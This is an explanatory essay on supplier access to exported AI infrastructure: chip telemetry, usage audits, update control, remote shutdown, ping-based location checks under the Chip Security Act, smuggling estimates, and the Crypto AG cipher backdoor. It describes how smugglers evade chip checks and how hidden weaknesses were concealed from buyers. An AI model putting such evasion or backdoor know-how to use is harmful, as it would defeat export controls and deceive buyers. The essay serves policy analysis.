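# Should exporters keep monitoring access to the AI infrastructure they sell abroad?

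## What a supplier can keep after selling AI infrastructure abroad

AI infrastructure is the equipment and software that AI runs on: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud services that rent them out, and the trained models. A handful of mostly American companies supply much of it to the rest of the world. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips, especially to China, and exporters need a licence for many sales. A licence controls who may buy the chips, but by itself it does little to establish where they are a year later or who is using them.

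Retained access is any ability the supplier or its government keeps to observe or control a product after export. The exporting state is the government whose law governs the sale. The host country is where the equipment is located or where people use the service.

### What is for sale

The subject has become pressing because the United States now markets whole AI systems abroad as packages. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department opened the American AI Exports Program, under which consortia of companies offer foreign buyers everything from chips to finished applications. Companies sent in 78 applications by the end of June, according to the department's export promotion agency, the International Trade Administration, in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department picked 33 consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports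 list of 33 consortia*, reported that the scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence", and that a second phase, for single deals, would open on 30 November. IANS, in *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), counted 19 companies leading the 33 consortia. Selected consortia get diplomatic help, quicker review of export licences and referrals for federal financing, but not a contract or a guaranteed licence.

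A package must cover five layers: hardware (which can include cloud services), data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. The buyer may end up with one of four products, and which one largely determines how much access the supplier starts with. A company that sells chips outright keeps little beyond the warranty and software updates. With a complete data centre, the supplier's access depends on who runs it. A cloud provider still operates the machines, so it knows who rents them and can close an account. A model can be supplied as a service, which gives the supplier much the same access as a cloud provider, or as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the holder can run without the model's maker. Continued access to a chip therefore has to be added, while a cloud provider has a good deal of access unless the buyer negotiates to remove it.

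The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required applicants to explain which companies would build, own, operate and support the package, and what privacy and security measures it would include. It did not require them to state what monitoring or means of shutdown they would keep after delivery. This omission is odd because the buyer's sovereignty depends a good deal on what the supplier keeps, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the programme as the sharing of "a trusted, sovereign AI stack", according to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

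### From location to the off switch

Imagine a data centre with 10,000 American chips. A local company owns it and rents out the computing power to a hospital group, a bank, the tax ministry and several AI start-ups. The supplier could keep six forms of access to the data centre, listed roughly from least to most intrusive.

**Location verification** is any method of confirming that an exported chip is where it should be. If the owner of 10,000 chips secretly sold 800 across the border, a working check would find 9,200 at the site and the other 800 either elsewhere or not responding. But a chip may fail to respond without having been moved. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that large operators rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection. Location also reveals little about how a chip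 is used. In the CSIS example, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

**Telemetry** is technical data that equipment sends about itself, such as its location, health, load and software version. In the imagined data centre, the supplier might see 6,000 chips drawing nearly full power for two months, with heavy traffic between them, which would suggest that someone is training a large model. If the load on another 4,000 chips rose every morning and fell at night, those chips would probably be serving office workers. The supplier still would not know who the customers were.

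NVIDIA already offers data centre operators a program that streams readings from their machines to a portal on its own platform. The software NVIDIA (2026) has published for this records power, temperature, utilisation, memory, errors and network use. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a panel for each machine that lists its software versions and the result of an integrity check. The service also offers attestation, a cryptographic proof from a device of its identity and the software it runs, which makes reports harder to fake. Operators choose whether to install the program, which can read data from the machines but not control them. NVIDIA also says its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that if the company discovered smuggled chips through the portal,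 it could not switch them off, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there. A smuggler who knew this would presumably not install the program, so voluntary telemetry is weak against deliberate concealment, though it is good for finding faulty fans and mislaid stock.

**Customer records.** A usage audit checks who uses a system and for what. The milder version checks only the paperwork. It would tell the supplier that a start-up with an office in Singapore has use of the 6,000 busy chips for two months. A closer look at the start-up's ownership might reveal a parent company in Shenzhen, so the usefulness of the records depends on how carefully someone investigates who is behind the customer named on the contract.

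**Audit of content.** A fuller usage audit would also cover customers' prompts, training data, code and results. It would be the surest way to discover that a lawful customer was building software to break into power grids. The same access would also let an auditor read a hospital's patient files or a ministry's tax returns. Automatic filters that flag only certain kinds of work would reduce this exposure, but customers would have to trust whoever wrote the filters.

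A supplier can keep **control of updates**. Chips depend on drivers and other software that the maker regularly revises. If the maker stopped sending updates, the 10,000 chips would still work the next morning, but over the following months security flaws would go unfixed and new models might not run. A supplier who can install new software on a machine may also be able to add any of the other forms of access later. A contract that rules out a kill switch therefore gives the buyer less protection than it appears to if the buyer accepts updates without inspecting them.

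**Remote shutdown** is the supplier's ability to disable a product or service from a distance, or to let it fail by withholding updates. The slow decline just described is one form of it. Disabling the whole site directly stops it within minutes, including for the hospital and the bank. A cloud provider can avoid that by closing one customer's account, but a chip maker that does not know which customer is using which chip cannot cut off just one.

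The order is rough. A shutdown switch exposes no secrets, so a hospital might reasonably prefer a supplier that can turn off its machines to one that can read its files.

### Who holds the access, and for what

The company that made or runs the equipment usually holds any monitoring access, because it needs some access anyway for repairs and billing. The exporting state can also hold it. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identity. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", but the announcement gives no details of how. Up to 200,000 of the chips are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, where the operator will have the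 relevant records anyway. The bureau's monitoring matters more for the other 100,000, which are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company.

A host country could also hold the monitoring access. It has legal authority over the building and the people in it, and could require the owner to keep customer records and open them to a local regulator. The last candidate is an outside body that answers to neither government alone, like the international inspectors who monitor nuclear material.

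Each holder might want access for several purposes, and the forms of access are not interchangeable among them. Present American arrangements cover the purposes unevenly:

| Purpose | Access that would serve it | Present US arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping diversion, the movement of an exported item to a place or user that the export terms forbid | Location, telemetry | Licences for chip exports to five countries with a higher risk of diversion |
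| Stopping remote use by barred customers, who rent the computing power over a network from another place | Customer records | Customer checks in the Qatar deal and in a BIS rule of November 2026 |
| Catching misuse by a lawful customer | Audit of content | Not among the announced Qatar terms or the rule's stated aims |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Attestation, records of who enters and logs in | Physical and remote access rules in Qatar; security plans from applicants to the export programme |
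| Responding to a dangerous incident | Logs, a quick line to the operator, remote shutdown | Not among the announced Qatar terms or the rule's stated aims |

Most of the effort goes into the first two rows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers chip diversion and overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other listed countries. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, concerns the location of chips. Rules about who may enter a data centre also give model weights some protection, because they make theft harder.

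People who defend retained access often have the last row in mind, where an AI system does serious harm in a foreign data centre and nobody in the exporting country can see or stop it. A location check would be almost useless then, because it would only confirm that the chips were where they should be. Customer records would help a little more, because the authorities could use them to find out whom to call.

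Checks introduced for one purpose can also expand to serve another. CSIS recommends checks on cloud customers, like those banks must make to verify who their clients are, instead of heavy reliance on tracking chips. It describes the goal as "not to monitor" but then asks cloud providers to "verify and monitor high-risk AI workloads". A provider cannot identify a high-risk workload from a passport and a company register, so it needs at least telemetry and, in hard cases, probably has to look at content.

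### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) provides the terms that best describe a buyer's worries. The two political scientists observed that networks of finance and information tend to grow around a few hubs that are very hard to avoid, and that many of those hubs are in the United States. A state with authority over a hub can use other countries' reliance on it against them in two ways. It can gather information from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch many people. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

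A state that controls a network's hub may be able to monitor others without being able to cut them off, or the reverse, because each power also requires suitable laws and institutions at home. With SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both collect data and shut others out. On the internet, Farrell and Newman found, Washington could oblige companies to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut off whole countries. By NVIDIA's own description, its telemetry service also allows monitoring but not cutting off. Control of updates can let a supplier cut customers off without being able to monitor them.

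Farrell and Newman's theory does not apply to every export. They distinguish power over a hub from the older, simpler power that comes from selling something a buyer cannot get elsewhere. A chip supplier has this older kind of power over a country that depends on its next shipment. Control of a cloud platform or an update server that thousands of data centres rely on is much closer to power over a hub.

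A buyer has reason to fear both monitoring and the power to cut off access. A foreign government might use monitoring to learn which ministry is training what, or to read a company's plans. It might also shut down a hospital's machines during a dispute over tariffs. If it knows which services depend on which machines, it can make much more precise threats. Leaving the access with a company instead of a state offers limited protection, because, as Farrell and Newman argue, states get information largely by compelling the private firms that already collect it. Assurances from the present government help only so far, because the next one will still have the technical ability.

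Buyers who are afraid may go elsewhere. Farrell and Newman recall that Germany, faced with British control of the undersea telegraph cables, tried to develop wireless instead. CSIS expects something similar with chips, and thinks suppliers in Europe and Israel could gain by looking more neutral. But this is a forecast, and there are few alternatives to the best American chips. Some retained access is also welcome to buyers. The operator of the imagined data centre would probably welcome a warning that a rack was overheating, and would certainly want security updates.

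### Five questions for each case

Weighing these fears and benefits requires evidence, and a fair amount exists, both from AI and computing and from older trades such as arms and nuclear fuel. The cases differ so much that we can compare them only by asking the same questions about each.

1. **What access does the supplier keep?** The contract and the engineering can give different answers, as when a machine has a shutdown function that no clause mentions.
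2. **Who holds it?** This covers the party that operates the access day to day and any government that can give that party orders.
3. **Did the buyer agree to it, and can the buyer check it?** A buyer can sign a clause without any means of verifying it. NVIDIA publishes the code of its telemetry program, so a customer's engineers can at least read what it collects.
4. **What did it catch or prevent?** Detected violations are countable. Deterrence mostly is not, and a clean record may mean that nobody cheated or that nobody looked.
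5. **What did it cost?** The price may be money, lost sales, the host country's control over its own systems, or exposure to spying. The last of these does not come only from the supplier, because a channel through which equipment reports home is also a channel that a third party can try to break into.

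## Checking where exported AI chips are: the Chip Security Act

Location verification is the mildest form of access on the list above, and the US Congress may soon require it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a reliable way to detect whether someone has diverted them to China or another barred country. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much smuggling there is and how much of it location checks would detect.

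### How chips go missing

American chip designers often do not sell directly to the chips' users. A chip may go from a factory outside the United States to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally its user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. Since most of the chips are made abroad, American officers have little chance to intercept them.

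In a common smuggling method, a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on the governance of computing power, described this method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

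BIS tries to catch such schemes with trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and some visits to buyers abroad. These have led to indictments, but the agency learns little from them about the many chips that nobody has reported. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in May 2025. Officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they already suspected, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can work well, but only against a known suspect, and the buyer has not agreed to it.

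In the two largest alleged diversion cases, the question was whether chips were in the buildings where they were supposed to be, which a routine location check is designed to answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes both cases in *Diversion and resale* (2026). US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. They also allege that the front company had no room to store or use that many servers. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case is proven. Megaspeed says that verifiable evidence does not support the reports, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

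### Estimating the total

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is similar, at 466,000 chips, but its 90% range runs from 211,000 to 1,086,000, so the true number could be half or double the estimate Tavenner cites.

To reach the figure, Epoch AI's researchers first listed every publicly alleged case of diversion, about 157,000 chips in all, and reduced the total somewhat for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived. They then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which makes the estimate very uncertain. If 25% of all diversion comes to light, 100,000 known chips imply 400,000 in total, but at 80% they imply 125,000, and at 10% a million. The researchers used a median detection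 rate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%.

The second route starts inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers are fairly easy to find. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The total was somewhat higher than the first route's, with an even wider range. The final estimate combines the two.

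Other published estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 for both years combined. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI also took its 2024 dealer numbers from CNAS.

The public evidence is enough to show that smuggling is not trivial. By Epoch AI's count, the publicly alleged cases alone involve AI computing power equal to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, and in October 2026 the company called diversion "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has. But on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with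 our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### How a ping locates a chip

The method that has attracted most interest is ping-based location verification, which works out how far away a chip can be from the time it takes to answer a message. It depends on a feature that modern AI chips already have, the ability to prove their identity cryptographically. A check has five steps:

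1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip, and keeps the means to recognise a signature made with that key.
2. The exporter records where the chip is supposed to be.
3. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. An old recorded reply would be useless, because the number is new each time.
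5. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance between a server and a chip is 200 km multiplied by half the round-trip time in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds.

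Because part of the route might be faster than fibre, a cautious inspector could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The 2-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 300 km, while a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the inspector could still easily tell the two cities apart.

The calculation gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server. Indirect cable routes, busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all make it seem farther away than it is. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, but it could also come from a chip in Singapore with a poor connection. So a fast reply is enough to clear a chip, but a slow one means it needs further checks. Repeating the ping or using a closer server may settle the question. Replies to several servers also narrow the area, because the chip has to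 be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

How much precision an inspector needs depends on which countries are nearby. A circle of 200 km around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, which hardly matters if the worry is China. The same circle around Hanoi would include Chinese territory, so a 2-millisecond reply there would prove much less. Satellite positioning is more precise, but its signals do not get through the walls of data centres and are easier to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that did much of the early work on the idea, concluded that timing was precise enough for export control and suggested combining it with a central register of chips.

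Checking chips' locations also looks cheap. Transformer reports IAPS estimates that updating the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million, and that the checks would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. For comparison, Megaspeed alone bought at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips with rented cloud servers, so the new servers may not all be needed. However, checking every exported chip for years would be much harder than a demonstration, and the estimates come from people who favour the policy.

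### What a ping leaves open

The ping check can confirm that a chip is near a server, but it cannot establish why a chip has not responded. The chip may be switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. In the imagined data centre where the owner has secretly sold 800 of 10,000 chips, the check would produce a list of 800 chips to investigate. The list would make an inspection much more useful, because the inspector could ask to see those particular chips, but without a visit it would not prove that any were missing.

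Fist told Reuters that the method would give only a general, country-level location, but that BIS could use it to separate the chips abroad that had very probably not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look. This sorting would help a small agency a lot, even with many errors.

A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip, which is a large gap. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Even a perfect location check would not detect the remote use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* criticised location checks in 2025 for not identifying the user. It also called real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but that claim has held up less well, since NVIDIA's software now monitors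 more than 100,000 chips.

The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who obtained the key could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a determined adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to get it. Smugglers who resell a few dozen chips are unlikely to have the skills to do this, but a state-backed buyer of 10,000 might, so the check is probably weakest against the customers that Washington worries about most. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

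A location check can detect smuggling only after the chips have moved. By the time a ping fails, they may already be in Shenzhen, where American officials cannot seize them, though officials can still stop the next shipment to the same middleman. The check's value therefore depends on how often the chips are pinged and how quickly BIS acts on the results.

### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in the autumn of 2026 by Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough public comparison of pings with the alternatives. It considers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers three quite different techniques.

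They judged each method by four criteria. It had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, that the result is right, that a cheat cannot easily fake it, and that the inspector can do it again next month. Only two methods met all four:

| Method | How it places a chip | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
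| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips in for examination | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector looks at the chips over a video link | No |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's equipment | No |
| Geolocation by satellite | The chip's position comes from GPS signals | No |
| Geolocation by network | The chip's network connections suggest where it is | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Reply times limit how far away the chip can be | Yes |

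All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. This makes sense because smugglers have a strong reason to lie, and a stock list or video depends heavily on the honesty of the person who supplies it.

The researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling in each one what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Tavenner reports that physical inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so the ranking does not depend on one favourable assumption. But nobody has yet run either method across all exported chips, so the researchers had no real detection rates to compare with their simulated ones. The method that detects more chips per dollar also may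 not detect the most chips in total.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations" and that inspections remain a useful supplement, especially for following up leads. The checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but he thought it impossible to know exactly how much. He also thought enforcement could not prevent smuggling completely, and described the aim as finding and breaking up the large rings. The team recommended that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, which at present would mean visits or pings.

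### What the bill would require

The bill has changed a good deal since 2025. The first version gave the government 180 days to put location checks in place. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. On 28 June Representative Bill Huizenga, the sponsor in the House, offered a further revision as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out a sequence of deadlines for the Commerce Department:

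- Within 210 days of enactment, it must report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends and what they would cost.
- Within 270 days, it must publish draft regulations.
- Within a year, it must issue the final rule and require a "chip security mechanism" for the covered chips.

If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the requirement would apply by the end of that year.

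The term "chip security mechanism" includes three named options. The first is periodic audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site. The second is a periodic statement from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the department considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for. The third is ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server. The department may also accept anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

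The option of a company statement deserves some suspicion, since CSET's criteria were meant to exclude that kind of evidence. But the amendment seriously limits the option by requiring the American company to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could meet that requirement. A Malaysian company that owns its chips would probably face inspections or pings instead, so the bill could put the heavier burden on the buyers who most want to run their own infrastructure.

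The committee's version applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text applies it only so far as it is consistent with the recommendations in the department's own report, so the department could require very little if it recommended very little. The department could also waive the rules if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without such checks, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

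*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes a good practical criticism of the audits. The bill calls for them to be "periodic", but an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare the building for it. Nuclear inspectors come at random or at short notice for that reason. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations, but the bill doesn't require it to.

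Under the amendment, the department must set requirements only for chips that are designed or marketed for data centres and are outside the United States. The amendment also says that the bill should not be read as directing the department to require hardware changes, a kill switch or geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* slightly overstates this when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The amendment does not prohibit them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged, so buyers have no guarantee that a kill switch will never be required.

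By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) described the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills that senators might add to their version. Negotiations were continuing on 18 November, and Rehman then expected the final text in December. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so the main uncertainty is whether the chip provisions stay in it and, if so, which version of them does.

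### The industry's objections and NVIDIA's software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

"Untested" is fair if it means untested at the scale the bill would require. The June amendment is a partial concession on this point, because it puts an assessment of feasibility and cost before the rules. "Infeasible" is harder to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the opposite. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026),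 Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". This is only Foster's recollection, and he has an interest in the outcome. He acknowledged that NVIDIA "never put anything in writing", and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

Some of the bill's supporters also have an interest in seeing it pass. Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting it in June 2026, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

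NVIDIA's conduct is better evidence than either letter. When it announced Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service described in the first section, in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. It would not discuss whether this could help to stop smuggling, and it left the software optional. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, it announced that it would require the software from neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now describes the software as a way to verify the location and identity of its products for export compliance. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the software uses signal delays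 as well as telemetry to judge whether chips are where they should be. If so, NVIDIA is using much the same method that its trade association called potentially infeasible eight months earlier.

The new requirement is narrower than the bill, since it applies to only one manufacturer and one kind of customer. NVIDIA could also drop it when the political pressure eases. It would do little about a shell company that bought servers through a reseller and never claimed to be a cloud provider. The service monitored a little over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. NVIDIA also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, but a single visit has limits. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes a $120 million order, arranged by a broker for a Chinese appliance company, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection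 by NVIDIA staff.

### What the buyer would give up

Congress has not yet required location checks, so compulsory checks have not caught any smuggling so far. The burden on buyers is easier to judge. A ping reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing, so a hospital's files would be no more exposed than before. Some buyers would gladly accept the check if it got them their chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that if a promise to use Fleet Intelligence helped to win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He objected to delays and to rules that treat honest customers across a whole region as suspects.

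The records are more sensitive than the pings. Huizenga's amendment would allow the Commerce Department to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in selling, shipping or guarding the chips. This would greatly help BIS, which now knows almost nothing about where the chips are or who uses them. But it would also give the US government a map of other countries' AI capacity, which spies would want to steal. The amendment requires the department to work out how the rules would apply in countries with strict data laws, but it does not include host governments in its list of those to consult. Buyers would presumably consent just by accepting the terms of sale.

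The industry's larger fear is that foreign customers will not believe that the chips check only location. China has already questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips, a dispute the next section covers. Transformer reports that NVIDIA regards tracking and back doors as the same problem because both reduce overseas customers' trust. The two are technically different, but a buyer cannot fully verify that a chip with tracking has no back door. Most buyers would probably complain but accept a location check for now, because chips from Huawei, the obvious alternative supplier, remain well behind NVIDIA's.

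They would have better reason to object to a stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and a chip could not connect until its licence had been verified. This would stop smuggled chips from working, whereas a ping can only show that they are missing. It would also let whoever issued the licences stop a lawful customer's chips by refusing to renew their licences.

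## Secret access in exported equipment: Crypto AG and the suspicions about Nvidia's H20

Buyers who suspect that a location check hides something worse can point to Crypto AG. For decades, this Swiss company sold governments encryption machines without telling them that American intelligence had weakened the machines and then bought the company. In July 2025, China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's H20 chip, with much weaker evidence.

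### How the CIA came to own a cipher company

Most of what the public knows about the operation comes from *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF. It drew on internal histories by the CIA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Both agencies were proud of the operation and had reason to exaggerate. But Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, find the essentials convincing because the two agencies wrote in opposition to each other and still agreed on them.

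American involvement grew in stages:

- In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. Other countries would get older, weaker models.
- In 1967 Crypto launched an electronic machine whose inner workings the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had designed.
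- In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm helped them hide their ownership.
- In 1993 the BND, afraid of exposure, sold its share to the CIA for $17 million.
- In 2018 the CIA sold off the company's assets.

The 1951 deal was much like an export control, since it only limited who could buy good equipment. When electronic circuits later replaced gears, Hagelin needed outside help. The NSA provided the design, so it could also decide how secure the machines would be.

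The machines scrambled each message with a stream of characters that looked random, but in the rigged models the stream repeated often enough for experts with powerful computers to find the pattern. The agencies had no hidden entrance to the machines, so they still had to intercept the messages from radio signals or cables. The weakness cut the time needed to decode some messages from months to seconds. Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else.

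More than 120 countries bought from Crypto. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. Miller gives several examples of what this was worth:

- During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the NSA read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo.
- While Iranian militants held American hostages in 1979–81, the NSA could answer President Carter's questions about Tehran's reactions roughly 85% of the time, according to its director at the time.
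- During the Iran–Iraq war, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent with Crypto machines. They could read 80% to 90% of Iran's communications.
- In 1982 Washington passed intelligence about Argentina to Britain during the Falklands War.

The secret access achieved a great deal for the countries that held it, but it worked best against customers who trusted the seller. Its targets included the NATO members Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company's Western ties, so the access hardly worked against the main adversaries, at least directly.

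Secret access to Crypto AG's devices also raised awkward questions about what the United States had learned. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reports that the customers included South American dictatorships that cooperated in persecuting their opponents. If American officials were reading these governments' messages, they may have known about murders that they did nothing to stop.

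### Why the buyers stayed

Some of Crypto's own engineers noticed that something was wrong. Two of them worked out that they could break one model's code by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Another, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and the company fired him in 1977.

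Customers had a harder time finding the weaknesses. The agencies required that the usual statistical tests not detect them and that they look like human error if anyone did find them. When Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War, Crypto sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a respected mathematician who secretly worked with the agencies. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an outdated speech scrambler but that their main Crypto machine was "unbreakable", and they kept buying from the company.

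The largest crisis came in 1992, when Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging. The BND secretly provided $1 million to free him, and he then took his suspicions to the press. Crypto's chief executive denied the allegations on Swiss television, though he knew the main ones were true. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once. The full story came out only in February 2020.

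Dover and Aldrich offer some reasons for this loyalty. New machines were expensive, and nobody could guarantee that another maker's would be safer. Some governments may also have worried more about their neighbours than about the United States. Argentina may have tolerated American eavesdropping as long as Chile was not listening, until the Americans helped Britain. By 1996, there was a wider choice of encryption, and more countries were using their own ciphers.

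Many Crypto AG customers kept buying for years after they became suspicious, contrary to the simplest version of the industry's warning, that customers will leave as soon as they suspect a supplier. But they stayed partly because they lacked alternatives, so an exporter shouldn't take continued orders as a sign of trust.

### What the Swiss inquiry found

The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, questioned 32 current and former officials for its public report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company exported weak cipher machines. Swiss intelligence then collected technical details so that it could break the codes too, and later did so with American consent.

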